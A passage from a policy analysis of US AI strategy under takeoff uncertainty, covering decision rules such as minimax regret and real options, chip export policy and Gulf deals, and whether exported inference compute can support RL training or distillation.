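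Another fault is that adding a strategy can change the government's choice between the existing ones, even if it doesn't adopt the new one. For example, if the hedge's payoff in A is 70 again and the list gains a crash programme with payoffs of 145 in A, 10 in B and 5 in C, the best payoff in A becomes 145. The hedge's regret there rises from 30 to 75, which is now its largest. Adoption-first's largest regret rises to 125, and the crash programme's is 85. Frontier-first's stays at 70, which is now the smallest, so the government switches from the hedge to frontier-first, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

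This breaks what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is the one chosen. Anderson and Zachary find that regret rules break it very often. They also point out that comparing options two at a time can produce a cycle, as it does in the invented table. The hedge beats frontier-first, with a largest regret of 30 against 45, frontier-first beats the crash programme, 45 against 50, and the crash programme beats the hedge, 60 against 75.

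The practical danger is that someone could manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary worry about firms doing this through the projects they submit to a public planner, but an agency that wanted frontier-first could do much the same by adding an extravagant crash programme to the options in its briefing papers. It could also leave out a future. Without C, frontier-first's largest regret is only 10, and it wins easily. Leaving out B changes nothing, because none of the three original strategies has its largest regret there. Anderson and Zachary show that a few scenarios typically determine the answer, and that there are at most *n* + 1 of them if a plan consists of *n* quantities that planners can vary continuously. Planners who use minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

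A fixed standard offers some protection. Suppose the government wants a payoff of at least 50 in as many futures as possible. The hedge meets that standard in all three futures, frontier-first and adoption-first in two each, and the crash programme in one. Adding or removing the crash programme doesn't change the other strategies' results. Someone still has to justify choosing 50, but everyone can see which number was chosen.

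Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, is the best-known defender of minimax regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, finds that theorists of policy choice have used the minimax approach more than any other since a paper he published in 2004. He defends minimax regret as a general approach and has not proposed it as the rule for superintelligence policy. His paper on superintelligence with Jeff Dominitz is mainly about whether AI will overcome the problem of missing data. In it, they say they like minimax regret because the largest regret measures how far a choice could fall short of the best one, but they don't claim that the rule is more intelligent than maximin or expected value. They also object to analysts who assume more than the evidence supports, which Manski calls "incredible certitude".

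Dominitz and Manski come closer to answering the critique in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (November 2026). They distinguish their practical aim of improving the decisions people actually make from a theory that values consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. On this view, a government with one list of strategies has little reason to care what it would have chosen from another. This reasonably answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't deal with manipulation, because the standard theory takes the list as given, and in a real government the agencies that compete for money help to write it.

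The same paper offers a partial remedy for dependence on the list of futures. Officials give each future a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs among the possibilities. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to one, so an official can lower C's weight without raising A's. In the original table, a weight of *m* on C reduces frontier-first's regret there to 70*m*. The hedge remains the choice until *m* falls below 3/7, when frontier-first replaces it. This threshold shows officials how seriously they must take C for the hedge to make sense, which they couldn't learn from a list that either includes C or omits it. Dominitz and Manski also allow for an unnamed future outside the list, if officials can set limits on how good or bad it might be.

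### What waiting is worth

Anderson and Zachary assume that the planner decides once, and they leave out how a decision opens or closes later options. Those options matter greatly for exports, because a government that holds back a shipment this year can still send it next year but usually can't get back one it has sent.

Economists have a well-developed theory of such choices. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on wild land when people may later learn how valuable it is in its natural state. They showed that building has a hidden drawback even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because it destroys the chance to use what people learn later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended this reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared a firm's opportunity to invest, which economists call a real option, with a financial option, which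 gives its owner the right but not the duty to buy something later. A firm that builds a factory today uses up its option, so the expected profit has to cover the value of that option as well as the cost of the factory. The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents an engineering version of this approach alongside robust decision making.

In another invented example, a government can approve an irrevocable export of AI chips that earns 10 points now. If takeoff is slow, the export earns 5 more points later. If takeoff is fast, the chips strengthen a rival and the government loses 50 points. The government can instead wait until it knows whether takeoff is slow or fast, and export only if it is slow, but waiting forfeits 4 points.

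Let *q* be the probability of a fast takeoff. Exporting now is worth 10 + 5(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, or 15 − 55*q*. Waiting is worth 11(1 − *q*), because the government earns 11 if takeoff is slow and nothing if it is fast. Waiting is better once *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

The export makes an expected profit whenever *q* is below 3/11, or about 27%. But between 9% and 27%, the government should still wait, because waiting is worth more. Erdil's estimate of about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 falls in this range. At 20%, exporting now is worth 4 points and waiting is worth 8.8. So even a forecaster who thinks a fast takeoff unlikely might have good reason to delay an irrevocable sale.

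Competition makes waiting less attractive. Suppose there is a probability *r* that a rival takes the whole market while the government waits. Waiting is then worth only 11(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). If *r* is one half, waiting is better only when the chance of a fast takeoff exceeds about 19%, rather than 9%. With *q* at 20%, exporting now is better if the rival's chance of taking the market is above 6/11, or about 55%. The rival's chips might also do harm in a fast takeoff. If the government would lose 30 points from that harm, then with *q* at 20% and *r* at one half, waiting is worth only 1.4 points and exporting now is clearly better.

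This makes the rival's ability to supply the market as important as the takeoff forecast. Chinese chip production is far behind, so a rival would struggle to replace a large shipment of American chips. Waiting therefore has a smaller downside for chips than for models like those Chinese developers already publish.

The calculation also assumes that the government will recognise a fast takeoff in time. If it missed the signs and exported anyway, it would earn 6 points and then lose 50. With *q* at 20%, waiting is worth 8.8 points multiplied by the probability that the government would recognise a fast takeoff. If that probability is below 5/11, or about 45%, exporting now is better than waiting, though never exporting might be safer than either if the losses were larger. The dispute over what OpenAI's pretraining figures mean suggests that officials shouldn't count on recognising a fast takeoff.

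A government that plans to wait should therefore decide in advance which developments would make it act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If the two measures were comparable, Claude's share of Anthropic's research work in August would be about halfway to the second trigger. An official who needs a year to tighten export rules would have to act at a lower threshold.

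Minimax regret is a blunter rule for the same export problem. Waiting has a regret of 4 if takeoff is slow, and exporting has a regret of 40 if it is fast, so the rule favours waiting even if the chance of a fast takeoff is one in a million. Here a rough probability is much better than none. The government might also find terms that let it sell now and stop later, though partners who can see that option will consider it a drawback.

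### Has anyone used these methods on AI strategy?

Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of a national AI strategy using robust decision making, minimax regret or real options. These methods have already been applied to other government decisions. Anderson and Zachary's paper includes a case study of buying electricity capacity in Britain, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a 2025 study that applied robust decision making to British state support for nuclear programmes. RAND has proposed robustness as a unifying principle for American national security planning. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a forum post, argues for applying methods of this kind to AI.

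Existing work on AI covers parts of the task. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) draws lessons from six archetypal strategies and identifies several "no-regret" steps. Taken literally, that is a high standard, because a step qualifies only if, in every possible future, the government could not have used the same money and staff better.

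Other researchers have tested how people would react in a crisis. Rich Girven describes 52 runs of exercises about artificial general intelligence, in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders spent two hours on one of nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Such exercises can expose missing powers or slow decisions that would not show up in a computer model. But nine scenarios are far too few for the kind of search that Lempert and colleagues had in mind.

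Among computational studies, Sytsma's tests of a follower's countermeasures come closest to a full analysis. Such an analysis would compare several national strategies in the same way, fix the weaknesses in the best ones and test them again, using a model that includes trade between countries.

Estimating the payoffs would be the hardest part. Climate economists have spent decades building models that estimate how policies affect income and damage, and Manski and two colleagues used minimax regret in 2021 to combine leading climate models. Yet the results of climate models can still change enormously with the assumptions. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that including five interacting climate tipping points raised one model's initial estimate of the damage from an extra unit of carbon emissions nearly eightfold. Models of AI strategy are much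 newer, so analysts would have to vary their payoffs at least as widely as their forecasts of takeoff.

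## Keeping frontier compute at home and selling access abroad

One hedge is to divide compute by purpose. The largest training clusters stay in the United States or with its closest allies, while other countries buy access to finished models, or smaller data centres that run them. American officials have already tried parts of this without waiting for a formal analysis. Egan (2025) gives the clearest statement of the approach in *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She wants the United States to control the world's most capable compute, supply partners with "subfrontier" amounts, and offer them useful AI applications so that fewer of them want frontier clusters of their own.

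Keeping the largest clusters at home insures against a fast takeoff, in which the side with the most compute could extend its lead, because no foreign government can seize a data centre in Texas. Egan concentrates on compute because governments can control chips, which are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, more easily than know-how, which leaks. The protection fades, though, because better algorithms halve the compute needed to match a given model about every eight months, according to Egan. At that rate, a partner with an eighth of the compute used to train today's best model could train an equally capable one in about two years.

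Selling access is insurance in case AI advances slowly, when customers and habits would matter more than a lead of a few months. American firms earn revenue abroad and can draw on foreign capital, land and electricity. Buyers get strong models without paying to develop them, but accept that somebody else trains the best ones. If the data centre is in their own country, they may also get faster responses and keep sensitive data at home.

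### Control, diffusion or leverage

Supporters of AI exports disagree about how much to sell and what to ask for in return. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, describes three positions.

Those who favour control would confine advanced chips, large clusters and the best model weights to a small group of allies, leaving out countries such as India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Most of them expect very powerful AI within a few years. They fear that a host government could steal weights from a data centre or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also worry that a race among three or four countries would leave each less time for safety testing than a race between two. Their strategy works only while China can't supply the countries they exclude.

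Advocates of diffusion mostly expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They want American firms to enter foreign markets early because cloud customers find it expensive to switch. Export controls can also create competitors. Winter-Levy mentions American limits on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow, and British bans on exporting textile machinery, which mainly caused British firms to lose customers.

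The third group would use exports as leverage. Some want only better AI security in return, such as protection for model weights and checks on who rents the chips. Others would ask a buyer to drop the Chinese supplier Huawei, support American positions at the United Nations or open its military bases. Negotiators have to judge their leverage correctly, and bargaining takes time. Microsoft complained about the long wait for licences to equip its partnership with G42, the UAE's leading AI company, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment.

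Egan's hedge draws on all three groups. It controls the frontier, diffuses everything smaller, and attaches security conditions to the sale. Its success therefore depends on where officials draw the line between frontier and subfrontier and whether partners accept it.

### Where the chips are

The United States starts from a strong position. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses early-2025 figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that place more than half of AI data-centre capacity in the United States, and more than three quarters in the United States and 18 close partners combined. Capacity planned through 2027 was about four times as large in North America as in either the Asia-Pacific region or Europe and the Middle East combined.

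Data-centre capacity was growing much faster in some other countries. SemiAnalysis expected Malaysia's capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, which would make Malaysia the third-largest data-centre country. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that, more than a sixth, so a data centre's location doesn't show who uses it. These projections predate the large Gulf deals, which will probably raise the Middle East's share.

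### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration set numerical limits for this hedge in its last days, in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. It capped chips by their total processing performance, which analysts often convert into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, then the industry standard.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
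|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | 49,901 H100 equivalents per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licences refused by default |

Small buyers in Tier 2 could acquire up to 1,699 H100 equivalents without a licence, and these didn't count towards the national cap. A Tier 2 company that met strict security standards and cut its supply links with China could install about 320,000 by the end of 2027.

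American cloud companies could build in Tier 2 under a general authorisation, but they had to keep at least 50% of their compute in the United States and 75% in Tier 1 as a whole, with no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. A company with a million chips could place up to 250,000 in Tier 2, spread over at least four countries. The rule also imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, but exempted published weights.

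The stated aim was to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, but the gap would have widened because the national cap was a fixed amount of processing power. CSIS equates 50,000 H100s with about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, so a country could have bought fewer chips with each new generation while American companies expanded freely.

Partners resented the caps. Poland and the Baltic states, strong supporters of American security policy, were in the same tier as Yemen. CSIS doubted that Tier 2 countries would simply move towards China and thought they might instead build modest AI industries of their own. The exemption for published weights gave them a reason to build on open models, and Chinese developers release the most of these. CSIS allowed that alienating these countries might be acceptable if human-level AI was two or three years away, but thought the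 rule could backfire if Washington wanted lasting influence. The caps were therefore a poor hedge, because whether they made sense depended on how soon human-level AI would arrive.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes protests from industry and American allies at the time, and lasting confusion about which parts still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the rule on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation that also ends the special export category for model weights and restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

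Nobody ever enforced the Diffusion Rule, so its record can't show whether the caps would have protected the American lead or driven customers away. But the rule lost its government's support within four months, which illustrates a risk that the payoff tables of decision theory leave out: a hedge may be abandoned before the future it insures against arrives.

### The American AI Exports Program

*Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that the United States was strengthening its own AI industry and keeping key technology from China but neglecting a third task, "strategic promotion". It recommends that Washington finance compute abroad, train foreign users and sign trade agreements that favour American AI and cloud providers, with strong security standards attached. Chinese firms would then find it harder to win customers who had come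 to rely on American systems.

President Trump's Executive Order 14320 told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems. The department's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (International Trade Administration, 2026) opened on April 1 and required each group of companies to cover five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware's value is American. Americans must also own at least 51% of the company behind the model, or, for an open-weight model, of the company that installs and supports it. Developers from China and other "countries of concern" can't supply the model. In exceptional cases, a buyer's national company may provide the hardware or the model for its home market.

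Chosen groups can receive diplomatic help, faster review of export licences and referrals for government finance, but they are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. The department received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that officials had expected a third as many and worried about having too few staff.

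On November 16 the department designated the first 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Salesforce's package is mostly software: AI agents that run on the company's existing cloud (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) On November 30 a second route opened for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal. These companies need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

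These designations permit marketing but aren't evidence of sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government may approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The program promotes sales abroad but has no counterpart to the Diffusion Rule's limits on compute there, and it relies on ordinary export licences to keep frontier compute at home.

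### Why buyers may ask for the wrong thing

In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht supports export promotion but expects problems with demand, because he thinks many governments misjudge what they need. In his view, some governments, including those of South Korea, Germany and France, want chips under their own control. They would still depend on foreign models, and on foreign suppliers to replace chips that wore out or became obsolete. Others haven't decided whether they need quick responses or cheap bulk processing, or whether they need secure facilities for government work or ordinary commercial ones.

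This matters to the United States as a seller because it wants customers who stay. A government that buys 100,000 chips to train its own model, and gets little from them, may blame the American product and try a Chinese one. Leicht sees a conflict among the goals of selling complete packages, selling a lot now and keeping customers later. He wants the United States to stop prescribing applications, give buyers some freedom to run open models on the hardware, and spend public money on insurance or subsidies. He thinks it has only a few years to do this before China makes enough chips to export its own packages.

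Some of the worries Leicht raised before the program opened have proved justified. Officials ran short of staff, and the Commerce Department dropped the five-layer requirement for its second route. His view of sovereignty is more debatable. He concedes that American deals restrict how buyers can use their chips. A government that fears losing access might reasonably insure itself by paying for a mediocre data centre that it controls.

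### The Gulf deals

The largest sales so far have come from direct deals between governments. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a partnership with the UAE that, according to Egan, includes a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The campus would be larger than the total capacity SemiAnalysis projected for Malaysia in 2027. The two governments were still working out the details and security measures in July 2025. Egan supports the partnership as long as safeguards prevent the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

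The newest agreement, with Qatar, is more specific about who gets the chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated November 23, the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 200,000 can go to data centres that American companies will operate in Qatar, and up to 100,000 to QAI, the national AI company. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the department will monitor compliance.

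Qatar's terms are much more generous than the Diffusion Rule's. If QAI's chips were all GB300s, they would exceed the 84,400 that an approved Tier 2 company could have installed by the end of 2027. A single American company running the other 200,000 chips would have needed almost 2.9 million similar chips worldwide to stay under the 7% limit. The deal still resembles the hedge, because Americans would run two thirds of the compute. Abu Dhabi's five gigawatts fit the hedge less well, because they would be "subfrontier" only if the largest American sites become much bigger.

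### How the hedge does in fast and slow futures

Assuming for now that a data centre sold for inference can't be used for training, the hedge does well in a slow takeoff. Exports bring in revenue and customers while Chinese firms are short of chips. This holds even if models are easy to copy, because someone still has to supply the hardware to run the copies. The clusters at home stay useful because they can serve customers when they aren't training models. Most of the regret comes from the export restrictions, since caps as tight as the Diffusion Rule's would have turned away business in the scenario where it mattered most.

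In a fast takeoff, how much the United States loses by having exported chips depends on what limits growth at home. If American companies can buy ten million chips next year but have electricity for only eight million, sending two million abroad takes nothing from American research, because those chips would have sat idle. Every additional chip exported is one fewer for a home cluster when clusters are most valuable. Egan reports that permits and energy supplies are already holding back American construction, which favours exports. If new power plants removed that bottleneck, the same exports would take chips that American companies could use.

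How much chip exports could hurt the United States depends as much on when AI takes off as on how fast. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. If that continued, a chip exported in 2026 would have about half the performance of a new one in 2028 and less than 1% of the performance of a new one in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation. Chips sold today would therefore hurt the United States much less in a late takeoff than in one that began within two years. Buildings and power connections last longer, but they need new chips, which officials can refuse to license.

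Gradual delivery helps for the same reason. Qatar's chips are to arrive over about two years, so if a takeoff came in 2027, some would not have shipped yet. Washington could keep those, though that would break a promise. The short life of chips also weakens the argument that early sales lock in customers. Customers will choose a supplier again each time they replace their chips, and Chinese chips may be on offer by then.

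Even if inference and training stay completely separate, a data centre that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, which a host government or a spy could steal. In a slow takeoff, the thief gets a model that competitors would have matched within months. In a fast one, the stolen copy might be good enough to start automating research elsewhere. Running the models only on servers in the United States avoids exposing the weights abroad, which makes it the safest option in a fast takeoff. But it gives buyers less of the local control that many of them want, so it is also the hardest option to sell if takeoff is slow.

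## Whether compute sold for inference can be used for training

Selling inference abroad while keeping training at home works as a hedge only if fungibility is low, meaning that buyers can't easily use compute supplied for inference to train models. A country can then export large data centres without exporting the ability to build frontier models. Fungibility was fairly low when pretraining took up nearly all the compute that went into a new model, but reinforcement learning has raised it because much of that work is inference.

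### What each workload needs from hardware

A chip stores a model's weights in memory and must move them to its arithmetic units before calculating with them. During pretraining, it processes thousands of tokens of existing text at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. When a model answers a request, it generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with a growing record of the text so far, so its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units.

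*Ban the H20*, a 2025 essay by Somala, estimates that chips use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export limits on arithmetic speed, is much slower at arithmetic than the H100. But it moves data faster (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.4) and can generate up to 20% more tokens a second, so the limits had still allowed China to buy an excellent inference chip.

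The two workloads also differ in how their chips need to be connected. In pretraining, tens of thousands of chips each compute a correction to the model's weights from their own share of the text, and they have to combine these corrections before the next step, so slow links leave them idle. In inference, a small group of chips runs each copy of the model, and the groups don't need to exchange data with each other. A frontier pretraining run therefore needed the newest chips in one place on an expensive network, while older chips at scattered sites could still serve customers well.

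Compute for inference and compute for training were never completely separate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that cut communication between chips by a factor of up to 500, and notes that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. But when startups pretrained models of about 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, the models performed worse than others of similar size.

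### How reinforcement learning uses inference

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, explain how reinforcement learning on a language model usually works:

1. Some of the chips, called the generator, run the current model and produce several attempts at a task, usually eight or 16. Each attempt is a rollout.
2. A test environment scores the rollouts, for instance by running the code the model wrote and checking whether it works.
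3. The system compares each score with the group's average. If four of 16 attempts earn a score of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
4. Other chips, called the trainer, adjust the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator, and the cycle repeats.

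Only the fourth step changes the weights. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal, so developers often discard it. They also discard attempts that take too long.

The share of the work that is inference depends on how many of the generated tokens the developer discards. Let *N* be the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token. Generating a token takes about 2*N* operations. Training on one takes about 6*N*, because the developer has to process the token and then compute how to change each weight. If the developer trains on a fraction *f* of the generated tokens, generation accounts for about 2/(2 + 6*f*) of all operations.

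Generation takes an even larger share of the chips' time because it uses them less efficiently. The last column below assumes that chips reach 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating and 40% when training, in line with Somala's estimates.

| Fraction of tokens kept (*f*) | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 77% |
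| 0.1 | 77% | 93% |

In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, 192 chips generated rollouts and 64 did the training, so generation occupied 75% of the chips, close to the 77% in the table. The match is partly luck, since the training chips reached only 10.5% of their capacity, but they still spent 30% of their time waiting for rollouts. The system discarded 60% of the rollouts, mainly because a few very long ones would have held up the rest.

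Other measurements of rollouts' share of training time vary. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 training steps of a 32-billion-parameter model and found that rollouts took 49% of the time, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a share as high as 70% for rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens and predicts that it will grow as models take on longer tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a training step takes about as long as its rollouts, which puts the share at about half. On these figures, compute that can only do inference can handle roughly half to three quarters of a reinforcement learning run.

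### What an exported site could contribute

An inference site can have a great deal of compute by the standards of past training runs. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an H100), would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% use. That is more than three times the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights, which was 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

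At the 10% utilization typical of generation, the site would do about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to write about 430 trillion tokens. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives ten trillion tokens as a rough figure for the text used to train a GPT-4-level model.

The rollouts are useful only if they reach a trainer, but the trainer can be far away. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) showed this in *INTELLECT-2* with a 32-billion-parameter model. One trusted cluster updated the weights while volunteers around the world generated rollouts, some on consumer graphics cards. Because anyone could join, validators checked that each volunteer had run the right model. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average, but the volunteers kept generating rollouts with older weights in the meantime.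 In a preliminary test on a much smaller model, rollouts from weights up to four steps old did not measurably harm training.

Inference took about 4.5 times as many operations as training in INTELLECT-2, or 82% of the total. By the formula above, that corresponds to using about 7% of the generated tokens. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model did worse than the one it started from, though they can't tell whether the decentralised method was the cause. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that distant chips can do most of the computation, but we can infer little from it about how capable the resulting model can be.

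By 2026 engineers had made the arrangement much faster. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a trainer in one data centre using spare inference chips in another. With an ordinary transfer, each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. With TensorHub, two chips waited 2.5 seconds and passed the weights on to the others, which waited less than half a second. At least one commercial coding model has been trained by reinforcement learning with generating chips in both the United States and Europe.

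*AuroraRL* (2026) identifies the link that carries new weights from the trainer to the generators as the most important one across regions. In *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, Jiang (2026) explains how to shrink that traffic. Chips store weights with limited precision, and near a value of 1, a common 16-bit format can record only increments of about 0.008. A single update might be 0.000003, so most weights round to the same stored number as before. Jiang reports that about 99% of them stayed identical from one training step to the next in the models studied. The trainer can therefore send only the changes, which might reduce a 500-gigabyte transfer to 500 megabytes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a working test over the public internet. Jiang says it is still unclear whether so few stored weights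 change with other training algorithms, and how far the approach can scale.

These results matter most for a developer that has some training chips but few other chips. If generation takes 77% of chip time, the developer can use more than three chips elsewhere for each chip it trains on. A Chinese company could keep a small training cluster at home and rent the rest of its capacity in Malaysia, where the data centre would look like any other that serves customers.

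A country that trains on inference chips would still need a good model to start from. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that the H20 doesn't by itself enable frontier development, because it serves and improves models that somebody has already pretrained. The think tank IFP replies that reinforcement learning and machine-written training data have made inference chips critical to building frontier models. Leicht is right about pretraining and IFP is right about later training, but the relative importance of the two has shifted. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its flagship models on the same pretrained base, GPT-4o, for 18 months, and all the gains came from reinforcement learning and other later training. OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so large domestic clusters have probably regained some of their advantage. But a country behind the frontier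 can still download an open-weight base that is only months behind and use its inference compute to improve it.

### Serving users or improving a model

Ord asks whether developers will use additional inference compute mainly to answer users in deployment or during training. Both uses may run on the same chips and even the same software, but what remains afterwards is very different.

Using more inference in deployment improves the answer to one question. Ord estimates that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might, with 10,000 times the usual inference, perform like one trained with 10²⁷, which would defeat any rule that relies on training compute. But the user has to run the extra inference again for the next question. Stolen weights are worth less when performance depends on heavy inference, because the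 thief also needs enough chips to run them at length. This also makes inference chips a more sensitive export.

Inference during training improves the model itself. Ord's example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which played 25,000 games against itself, using inference to search many moves ahead. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves this search had found without searching, and repeated the process with the improved network. The network began with no knowledge of Go, and after 40 days it played at roughly professional level without search.

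Doing the same with language models might produce very rapid progress, but Ord warns that it could also stall early or work only in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Responding to his later work on how much compute reinforcement learning requires, Epoch AI notes that public data on how reinforcement learning scales are limited and that its efficiency has probably improved. Governments therefore can't yet tell how much a given amount of exported inference would improve a model's capabilities.

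Somala describes another use that involves no training at the exported site. AI systems that do research run inference when they read results, write code and plan experiments. More inference compute lets more of these systems work in parallel, though the experiments they propose also need training compute. In a fast takeoff, this could be the most valuable use of an inference site.

### Distillation needs no exported chips

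Selling access creates a second leak even if every chip stays in the United States, because a customer can train its own model on the answers it buys, which is called distillation. The customer can do this with a system someone else built, unlike AlphaGo Zero's developers, who distilled their own.

The seller's chips generate the answers, so the customer needs only enough compute to train on them, which is 6*N* operations per token for a model with *N* active parameters. If the customer buys ten billion tokens of answers and uses them to train a model with 100 billion active parameters, the training takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, which 1,000 H100-class chips at 40% use could complete in about four hours. Limits on chip exports can hardly prevent a job that small.

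Distillation is limited because it requires a capable base model and can use only what the customer sees, which may not include the stronger model's intermediate reasoning. Sellers can also check who their customers are and look for unusually systematic requests. But answers that are useful to honest customers are usually useful as training data too, so a seller trying to stop distillation completely would have to stop selling. The hedge's two halves conflict here, since wider sales of the best models tend to shorten the catch-up lag.

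### What a seller can restrict

A seller could cap the size of each site. This would hinder pretraining but have less effect on rollouts, which run on small independent groups of chips. Chen and colleagues, for example, generated rollouts on 192 chips that worked as 24 groups of eight. A cap on a country's total compute would have more effect, but it would also reduce ordinary sales. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could split a large training run among several cloud providers to avoid notice.

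Weaker links between chips have the same drawback as smaller sites. They slow pretraining a lot but rollouts very little, as long as the chips running each copy of the model can still communicate quickly. Slowing communication among those chips too, or cutting memory bandwidth, would hinder rollouts, but it would also slow answers to paying customers, because the chips do the same computation for both.

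A contract can forbid a customer from training on compute sold for inference, even if the hardware can't prevent it. The Commerce Department's export control bureau has warned that providing access to advanced chips for training AI models may require a licence when the models could support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction (BIS, 2025). A contract would have to specify whether generating rollouts counts as training. A ban that excludes rollouts leaves out most of the work, but if the ban includes them, the seller needs to know how the customer uses the output. A software company testing its product and a laboratory improving its next model might both ask for 16 solutions to the same programming problem.

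Monitoring for weight updates is improving quickly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the regular pattern that training produces in a site's electricity use. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise they tried hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed for training by 93–267%. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings from the chips' own sensors, with a classifier trained on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised.

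Such methods would help to enforce a ban on pretraining or on running the trainer abroad. They would do much less about rollouts, because an inspector at a site that generates rollouts for a distant trainer would find only inference, as the operator had declared. Customer records and network traffic might still reveal frequent deliveries of new weights, but those deliveries are getting smaller.

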